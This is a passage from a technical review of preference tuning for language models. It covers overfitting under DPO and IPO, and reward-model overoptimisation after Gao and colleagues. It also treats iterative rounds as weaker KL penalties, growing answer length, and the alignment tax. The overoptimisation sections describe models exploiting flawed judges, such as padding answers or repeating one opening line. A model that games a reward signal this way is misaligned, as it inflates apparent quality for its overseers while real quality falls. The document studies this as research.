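Overfitting should be easiest to cause when the preference pairs never change. Chen and colleagues kept the pairs fixed in the runs they compared with DICE. Each round was one pass over about 9,600 pairs from the data set that both starting models had already been trained on.

After the second pass, Zephyr's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.13 to 1.89, and its AlpacaEval score also collapsed. When the reference model was reset between the rounds, the Arena-Hard score still fell from 13.10 to 5.15. Llama-3's score changed little, going from 24.78 to 24.04 with the old reference and from 22.20 to 23.55 with a new one.

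Chen and colleagues suggest that the decline may come from overfitting or from pairs that no longer reflect what the model writes. Either would lower an outside score, but the team could have distinguished them by checking whether Zephyr still ranked held-out pairs from the same data set correctly. A collapse this steep after one extra pass may also be a sign of unstable training. Llama-3's results show that two passes are not always too many.

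*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of long reasoning, repeated passes over the same data can work better than adding more data with the same amount of compute. Preference pairs may behave differently because their loss rewards widening the gap between two answers, not just closely matching one.

Several studies report that training on fixed pairs generalises less well than training on fresh answers. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained models to summarise one kind of text and tested them on another. DPO on Llama-3.1-8B won 89.87% of comparisons in the training domain and 58.09% outside it, a gap of almost 32 points. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an online method that scores each answer against others to the same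 prompt, had a gap of only 3.79 points. The study describes the large gaps as consistent with overfitting. But GRPO won 62.57% in the training domain, which puts it at about 58.8% outside, nearly level with DPO. DPO's gap was larger because it won far more often in the training domain. The test also changed the type of text along with the prompts, so it measures something broader than overfitting.

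*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) makes a theoretical case that DPO overfits more than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Its upper bound on DPO's shortfall contains an extra error term that PPO's lacks, but a looser upper bound does not prove a larger error. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation directly in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They found that RLHF was much less likely than direct fine-tuning to make a model memorise the data used in its reward-modelling and reinforcement learning stages. Learning directly from preference pairs with IPO made the model more likely to reproduce training data than RLHF did, even though IPO was designed to prevent overfitting.

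### A loss with no lowest point

The theoretical case against DPO comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO. Take one prompt with two answers, and let $\Delta$ be the winner's $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ minus the loser's. If judges always prefer $y_w$, the DPO loss on the pair and its slope are

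$$\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$ and every positive $\beta$, so the loss has no minimum, however large the penalty weight. The loss therefore keeps pushing the losing answer's probability towards zero.

The penalty does work when judges disagree. If a share $p$ of them prefer $y_w$, the average loss is lowest at

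$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.8$, the best gap falls from 13.9 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1.4 nats at $\beta = 1$. As $p$ approaches one, the logarithm grows without limit, and no fixed value of $\beta$ can keep the gap finite.

Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples make them look unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer one answer in a pair, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time. With a single label, every pair looks certain, and one label in five favours the worse answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this makes overfitting a substantial practical risk for language models, where possible answers far outnumber labels. They expect RLHF with a separate reward model to be less prone to overfitting, because in practice the reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite scores that certainty would require.

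IPO's fixed target is $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$ in the original paper, half the target in Wu and colleagues' version. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained model should choose the winner 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's optimum is 100% at both values of $\beta$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three answers, where A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten seeds. DPO ended up always choosing A, whatever penalty they tried, while IPO stayed near its starting point when the penalty was strong. In another toy data set, DPO drove the probability of an answer that had never won to zero. Answers that never win are common in real data, where many answers appear only once.

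This overfitting may matter less in practice because training runs are finite. As the gap widens, the push on a pair weakens, falling to 24% of its initial strength at $\beta\Delta = 2$ and just over 1% at $\beta\Delta = 5$. The toy runs drew nine pairs per step from a set of three, so they visited each pair about 54,000 times, compared with twice in Dong and colleagues' recipe. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb this kind of overfitting.

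Still, finite training can change the model a lot before the push fades. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching $\beta\Delta = 2$ takes a gap of 20 nats, which means changing the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of nearly 500 million. Over an answer of 200 words, that is only a tenth of a nat per word. Updates on similar pairs also add up, because all pairs share the same weights.

However, the analysis does not predict when test scores will start to fall. In Wu and colleagues' runs, IPO's scores fell earlier than DPO's, and fell further on AlpacaEval, though IPO should have avoided the declines if the unbounded loss were their main cause. In a single round on Zephyr, Chen and colleagues found that the two methods scored similarly, with IPO at 14.83% and DPO at 13.40% on the old pairs, and 18.51% and 19.03% on new ones.

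*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO gives every pair the same finite target, so it exaggerates small differences and plays down large ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO's control of the ratio between two answers' probabilities does not keep the model as a whole near its reference, since both probabilities can drop together.

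*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small example that DPO shares that weakness. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and a third answer zero. The only training pair says that the first beats the second. A model that gives the first answer 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 has a perfect DPO loss, although no judge has seen the third answer. PPO cannot reach this solution, because its penalty applies to the answers the model writes. In the paper's simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one such unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. This failure is close to overfitting in the strict sense, because the model fits the training pair perfectly but goes wrong on other answers to the same prompt.

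### Wrong labels

Mislabelled pairs are a cleaner test for memorisation. Random errors have no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorising each one. If it learns the wrong labels in its training set while getting worse at ranking new pairs, it is overfitting.

Errors that follow a pattern lead to overoptimisation rather than overfitting. If a judge always overrates long answers, the model learns to write long answers, and the judge rewards them on new prompts too. An automatic judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so overoptimisation is probably the more common problem in rounds without human labels.

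*TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that iterative training makes either kind of error worse. If round one's model becomes the reference for round two, its biases become part of the next objective, and later rounds may amplify them. The argument follows from the form of the loss and is plausible, but it does not establish how much of any observed decline comes from wrong labels.

### When every answer is new

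A model can overfit to its training prompts even if it writes new answers at every step and no pair ever repeats. It could learn what the judge prefers on those prompts without learning anything that helps on others.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analysed exactly this gap. Let $J_S$ be the average objective (reward minus KL penalty) on $n$ training prompts, and $J$ the average over all possible prompts. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent, they proved that

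$$|J(\pi_T) - J_S(\pi_T)| = \tilde{\mathcal{O}}\left(T^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}\right)$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the second term. Unusually, the bound does not grow with more steps, whereas standard results for this type of problem allow generalisation to get worse as training goes on.

The proof assumes that the true reward is known and is a linear function of fixed features, and that the training prompts cover nearly all the features that matter. It applies to the checkpoint with the smallest gradient, which may not be the last one. Li and colleagues tested the result only in small simulations. The proof shows that long training on fresh answers need not cause overfitting, but language models may not meet its conditions.

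Sampling new answers evidently does not prevent overfitting when the prompts repeat often enough. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many times they repeated each problem, sampling new answers each time. On 500 held-out problems, the models did about as well with a small set repeated 25 times as with a large set used once. At 100 repeats, the models showed clear signs of overfitting.

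This makes Chen and colleagues' suspected cause of the DICE drop, the fixed prompts, less likely. Their model had been trained on each prompt only about three times by the end of round three, not counting its original DPO training. The comparison is imperfect because a check for correct answers is far harder to exploit than DICE's self-scoring. Repeated prompts are even less likely to explain the declines of DPO and IPO in Wu and colleagues' runs and of SPIN in Ji and colleagues', since all of these used new prompts in every round.

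*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a run in which adding 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million did not improve performance, which suggests that a shortage of prompts was not the main limit. About 90% of the new prompts already scored above 0.5, which suggested that the model's answers were better than the reference answers, so the model may have had little left to learn from those prompts.

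Training prompts leave a trace in a model even when its performance on new prompts holds up. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed half the problems from two mathematics competitions into a training set, then tried to identify which half the model had seen. Tests based on the probability the model assigned to a text did little better than guessing. Asking the model to solve each problem again in a different way worked much better. The model tended to keep to its original approach on problems from training and switched more readily on the others.

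Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *From Representation to Readout* that reinforcement learning with checked answers can change a model's behaviour on problems it has already seen without a matching rise in its probability-based traces. Under supervised fine-tuning, the traces grew with the number of epochs, both inside the network and in its outputs. Reinforcement learning seems to leave the model with a habit of solving a familiar problem in one way. That habit is a form of memory, but it counts as overfitting only if the model gets worse at new problems.

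### Measured gaps in online training

*PIPer* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct test in online training with a model as judge. It trained models to write scripts that set up software environments, using a language model to assign rewards from −1 to 1. Over 45 steps, scores rose on both training and validation tasks, with only a small gap between them. In *DeltaMem* (2026), which trained models to manage an agent's memory, validation reward also followed training reward closely until both levelled off at about 0.75, but this reward came from a text-matching formula rather than a preference judge. Both tasks are narrower than open-ended chat, and *PIPer*'s 45-step run is short.

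In chat, it is harder to compare training and held-out rewards fairly. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tracked the training reward and, every five steps, its reward model's score on held-out prompts. But the training prompts came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the held-out prompts came from Arena-Hard. A gap between the curves could therefore reflect the different kinds of prompts as much as the fact that the held-out ones were new to the model.

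The reward model can also cause a gap between results on training prompts and on new ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so it took its prompts from the reward model's own training data. This is sensible, but the reward model is probably more accurate on those prompts than on new ones. Earlier training can have a similar effect. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), accuracy differed between training and test problems because the model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the training set.

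Dai and colleagues' method accounts for any gap between seen and unseen examples that exists at the start by subtracting the change on unseen examples from the change on seen ones. For chat, a team would also need to set aside some prompts at random from a single pool before the judge or the model trained on any of them.

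## Optimising an imperfect judge too far

Overoptimisation, in which the judge's scores rise while real quality falls, can occur even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried this on a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model gave the sponge answer 0.48 and the tornado answer −0.34.

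A judge's score reflects both the quality of the answer and the judge's error. Among a few answers, the one with the highest score is usually good. A longer list is more likely to include an answer that the judge scores far too high, and selecting by top score then picks that answer. Training gradually has the same effect, because each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether or not their scores are accurate.

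Random error alone would only slow the improvement in quality. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, quality rises half a point for every extra point of score. For quality to fall, the error must get worse as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

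### The curve and its peak

Collecting enough human ratings to trace this decline would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each judge, using either best-of-n sampling or the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They checked the results with the gold model.

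Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $R$ the gain in gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve, and they differ between the two methods. Broadly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how strongly the improvement fades. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $a - 2bd$, and for reinforcement learning it is $a - b\log d - b$, so

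$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\,a/b-1}$$

The gold score at these points is $a^2/(4b)$ and $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

In a reinforcement learning run with the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79, where $d = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, or 20 nats of KL divergence. The score is already 1.68 at 9 nats, and after the peak it falls to 1.35 at 64 nats and zero at 148. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping somewhat early lowers the score only slightly.

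The peak's position is much harder to predict, because it depends exponentially on $a/b$. If $b$ were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the peak would be at 41 nats, twice as far out. A team that stopped at 20 nats would then still get 95% of the best possible gain.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers per prompt. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

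Both formulas are empirical. The one for best-of-n sampling is better tested, since Gao and colleagues chose it from runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

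### What moves the peak

A larger judge delays the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, $b$ shrank smoothly as the judge grew, while $a$ stayed nearly constant. In the invented example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the best gold score from 1.79 to 2.24.

More preference data also helped, but $a$ and $b$ changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

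The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent overoptimisation, only changed how far the model moved along the curve of gold score against KL divergence. The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping. The penalty raised the judge's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more generally, a stronger penalty can keep a model from passing the peak gold score but can't raise that peak.

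### Peaks inside a single epoch

DPO has no separate judge to exploit, yet its results show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven penalty weights for each. SLiC stops widening the winning answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against those in the data set.

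Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with weak penalties peaked after a quarter of one epoch and then got worse. DPO training had not used any pair twice at that point, so repetition can't explain the decline. The team saved only a few checkpoints per epoch, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain.

With GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores, the reinforcement learning formula had about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well as that formula, so the data support a rise followed by a fall but don't single out one formula. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point, and its win rate declined almost at once. IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it hardly declined. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite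 over several rounds, with IPO's scores falling earlier than DPO's.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the decline happens because training leaves a model free to favour answers that nobody has judged, a weakness that Xu and colleagues demonstrated for DPO. In a toy language generation task with a single training pair, all three losses raised the probability of sequences that were not in the data, so the weakness is not specific to DPO.

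A team would have trouble noticing the decline from its training statistics. Neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak link, but only because larger models did better on both.

### Three rounds as one round with a weaker penalty

These curves describe a single run from a fixed starting point. Rounds add up to the same kind of run when the judge stays the same and the latest model becomes the reference each time. Ideally, $T$ such rounds end at the result given earlier, $\pi_0\,e^{\,Tr/\beta}$ up to normalisation. Each round multiplies the previous model's probabilities by $e^{\,r/\beta}$ and rescales them, so the second round gives

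$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_2(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} = \frac{1}{Z_1(x)Z_2(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The $Z$ terms depend only on the prompt, so they do not change the relative probabilities of the answers. Each round adds $r/\beta$ to the exponent, so $T$ rounds give exactly the same result as one round with penalty weight $\beta/T$. For example, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at about 0.033.

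In the bread example, suppose the model is equally likely to write the concise answer A and the padded answer C, and the judge wrongly scores C 0.1 points higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, this small error compounds, and C's share of the two rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity for training with automatically checked answers, and shows that the average score can never fall along this path because its rate of increase equals the variance of the scores. If every round works perfectly, the judge's scores will therefore rise each time, whether or not quality improves. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in image generators. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference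 Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference model as a regularisation setting, because training with a reference that moves every round optimises only the reward.

The identity can be combined with the curve for reinforcement learning. If the judge's scores on the starting model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_0] = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{Ts}{\beta}\right)^2, \qquad d = \frac{Ts}{\sqrt2\,\beta}$$

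Each round therefore adds the same amount to $d$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.28$, that amount is about 2. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ from before, the gold score changes like this:

| Rounds at β = 0.1 | Equivalent β for one round | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 16 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 64 | 1.35 |

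The score rises for two rounds and then falls, even though the procedure stays the same. At $\beta = 0.2$, each round would cover half the distance, and the score would peak around round four or five. A recommended number of rounds is therefore of little use without the penalty weight used with it.

The identity assumes a fixed judge, exact rounds, a constant penalty weight and a model that can represent the optimum. With DPO, the pairs must also cover the possible answers, and the labels must reflect how far apart the scores are. Teams usually treat the higher-scoring answer as the certain winner, which breaks this last condition. DPO then has no finite optimum, and how far the model moves in a round depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Shu and colleagues show that the errors of inexact rounds add up over the run. *TPMM-DPO* argues that a noisy reference can also change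 the direction of training, which no choice of $\beta$ would capture. If the team retrains the judge between rounds, as in the experiments of Wolf and Kirk, each round adds different scores.

One experiment agrees with the identity, at least in direction. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) put a 4-billion-parameter model through repeated cycles of DPO and tracked traits such as misanthropy. Traits could grow stronger from cycle to cycle when each cycle started from the previous model, but they did not in the tests that restarted every cycle from the initial model. The two set-ups differed in both the starting weights and the reference model, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

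### Answers that keep getting longer

Excessive length is the clearest example of a flaw that grows over the rounds. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model under conditions close to those of the derivation, with a fixed reward model as the judge and a new reference model each round. Under ordinary iterative DPO, the model's average answer on AlpacaEval 2.0 grew from 1,376 characters before training to about 5,600 by round three, almost three times the length of GPT-4's. Some of the added text was meaningless repetition.

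Whether the model had become worse depended on the test. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 29.6% after ordinary DPO and 45.5% after three rounds of iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 22.1% and 18.1%, a drop of about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are independent.

To control length, Liu and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

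Here $m$ is the usual DPO gap between the winning and losing answers, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.02. When a round begins, $m$ is zero and a pair of equally long answers gets a weight of 0.5 in the update. The weight falls to 0.12 if the winner is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter, so the shorter answer's win counts about seven times as much. At the ideal optimum, this is equivalent to subtracting 0.02 points from the judge's score for every token.

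With this term in the second and third rounds, answers stayed at around 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. The judge's average score for the model's answers also improved, from −5.28 in the second round to −4.31 in the third. But accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, still fell from 73.7% after the first round to 66.4% and then 65.8%. The drop in round two is about four standard errors. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a length penalty did not prevent overoptimisation in DPO and may even have made it worse.

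The judge can't be the only cause of these problems. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on 60,000 preference pairs in a single round, with PairRM as the judge throughout. The trained model's answers averaged 1,623 characters when the pairs contained answers written by other models, and 2,198 when Mistral had written them itself. In their iterative runs, which held the total amount of data constant, splitting the data into more rounds improved the scores but also made the answers longer.

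Shen and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how DPO handles pairs of similar answers. On a standard measure of sentence similarity, the two answers in a pair scored 0.86 when the model had written both, against 0.64 for answers from other models. PairRM has trouble ranking such close pairs, and DPO pushes them apart regardless. AIPO responds by changing the reference term in the loss. Write $s_\theta$ for the log of how much more probable the winner is than the loser under the model in training, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The loss is then

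$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

plus a term that keeps the winning answer probable. When $\alpha$ is positive, pairs count for more if the reference model already agrees with the judge, and for less if it disagrees. This partly works as a hidden length penalty, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

On Llama-3-8B, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2% with answers averaging 1,977 characters, compared with 38.8% and 2,066 for SPPO. On Mistral-7B, the gain over SPPO was only about one point, and AIPO's answers were longer. Shen and colleagues reported whichever round had the highest Arena-Hard score, which probably inflates AIPO's score on that benchmark somewhat. They also found that length was generally less of a problem with stronger starting models.

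### Errors that more data does and does not remove

More preference data is an obvious remedy for a flawed judge, but it corrects only some of the flaws. Let $r$ be the judge's score for an answer, $g$ the score that the people or models supplying the labels would give it on average, and $q$ its true quality, all on one scale. Then

$$r - q = (r - g) + (g - q)$$

The first gap is the judge's failure to learn the labellers' preferences. More comparisons reduce it, provided the judge is large enough to learn from them and the comparisons resemble the model's current outputs. The second gap is a flaw in those preferences. If labellers rate long answers higher than they deserve, more labels will only train the judge to reproduce that bias more precisely.

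In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality, so the second gap was zero by design. They call this the main limitation of their work. With human labels, both gaps are present, and true quality may start to fall earlier than a gold-model experiment would predict.

Even the first gap closes slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a judge learns from $M$ comparisons and the model may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, they prove that the average gain in quality is at most

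$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and each doubling adds at most about 0.7 nats.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest judge, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained almost as much, 99.0%, and only the results for the two larger judges were clear evidence against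 it.

Across the experiment, $\log M$ rose from 6.4 to 12.6, so by this law, 500 times as much data would only about double the safe KL budget. But Aouad and colleagues measured the height of the peaks more directly than their position. They also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model. The logarithmic trend may carry over to reinforcement learning, but the budgets in nats probably won't, because reinforcement learning uses KL divergence so differently.

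### Judges that write their verdicts

Many current judges are language models that write a verdict, with or without reasoning first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such judges in online DPO on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, then used its preferences to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold judge rated the writing models trained with these smaller judges every 10 steps for about 460 steps, on the Elo scale used in chess.

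In some runs, the writer's score rose and then fell sharply. With a 4-billion-parameter judge trained to reason before its verdict, a writer of the same size peaked at 803 Elo and finished at 501. With the untuned version of that judge, a writer peaked lower but finished higher, at 542. Across eight matched pairs of runs, writers lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict. All these runs used a frozen reference model, so overoptimisation does not require a moving one.

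A larger judge generally helped, as Gao and colleagues had found, even when it was larger than the writer. Writer size seemed to matter more than in their experiments. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320 and the two smallest near the end. But these peaks are measured in steps, and larger writers may have changed more with each step.

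The results also weaken the case for choosing a judge by its accuracy. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that judges with equal held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well. But Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version that agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out story pairs produced a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%.

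A weaker penalty improved results within the tested range. The peak rating rose from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$. The estimated KL divergence was under one nat even at $\beta = 0.002$, so these runs were probably still on the rising side of the curve, and a stronger penalty or fewer rounds would have stopped them too early.

The gold judge also misses some flaws. Raychev and colleagues found that, at the point in one of the verdict-only runs where the gold judge rated the writer highest, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

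## Forgetting, loss of variety and running out of useful examples

Forgetting, saturation and loss of variety can each make scores fall or level off even when the judge is accurate and the model has not overfitted. Loss of variety means the model's answers become so alike that a second or tenth attempt at a problem adds little.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the abilities lost through preference training the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measure it as a drop in average benchmark score:

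$$F(\pi) = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi)$$

Here $c_k(\pi)$ is the model's score on the $k$-th of $K$ benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. Kim and colleagues used five, covering general knowledge, instruction following, science questions, code and mathematics. After DPO on all the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, the average fell by 5.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B (from 76.9 to 71.4) and by 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 81.5 to 80.0).

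Forgetting happens because all abilities share the same weights, so an update that separates two chat answers can also disturb arithmetic. Some preference pairs cause more forgetting than others. Kim and colleagues sorted pairs into five groups by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two answers, and trained a separate model on each. Forgetting was 0.1 points in the group with the weakest prior preferences and 3.5 points in the group with the strongest. Training on the group with the strongest preferences also taught the model less about new preference pairs. If the model already agrees with the label, more training causes drift but little learning, and if it strongly disagrees, the weights have to change a lot.

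Kim and colleagues used this and two other features of the pairs to select 5% of the data. Llama then lost 0.9 points on the harmlessness task instead of 5.4, and its accuracy on held-out pairs rose more than it had with the full data set. But a random 5% also reduced the loss to 1.1 points, so most of the protection came from training on fewer pairs, which is roughly what stopping early does. Careful selection mainly helped the model learn more from those pairs.

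### Which abilities fall

An average can hide a severe loss in one ability, as it did for GSM8K in the SPPO comparison. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, gives a clear example with eight random seeds. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about company filings, using DPO with an added term to keep the winning answers probable. About two thirds of the pairs favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones with the figures removed. The other pairs favoured the correct software tool over a wrong one. Yuan then tested three tasks that require an exact output format, with 160 items each:

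| Task | Before training (%) | After 180 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Sort a query into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 |

Overfitting probably does not explain the 30-point loss. The average gap between winning and losing answers was 7.12 on the training pairs and 6.98 on held-out pairs, so what the model learned about preferences carried over almost completely to new pairs. In the four-measurement test, this is the case where only scores on unrelated tasks fall.

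Yuan suspects that sorting suffered most because it requires only a label, the format least like the long answers that training favoured. Three tasks are too few to establish this. Extraction also had no matching training pairs, yet its performance held steady, although its test items shared many companies and filing sections with the preference data.

Sorting accuracy dropped to 85.2% by step 20 and to 58.7% around step 90, then recovered slightly. Final accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across seeds. A team that tested the model only at the end of the run would have missed the chance to stop before most of this loss.

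At the low point, about one answer in five was not a valid category. The model had invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Later, it invented fewer labels but chose valid but wrong ones more often. Extraction accuracy also seemed to collapse around the same time, to 61.6% under exact matching, but it was 98.8% when Yuan accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. A team could easily mistake such a change in format for a lost ability and stop training unnecessarily.

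Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, looked for forgetting one question at a time, because learning one fact does not make up for losing another. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly afterwards. Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that did not repeat. On questions with $k$ options, if accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, they estimate the share due to luck as

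$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. Luck accounts for 2 of those 15 points ($0.2/3 \times 0.3 = 0.02$). The other 13 points are real forgetting, which is more than the 10-point fall in average accuracy.

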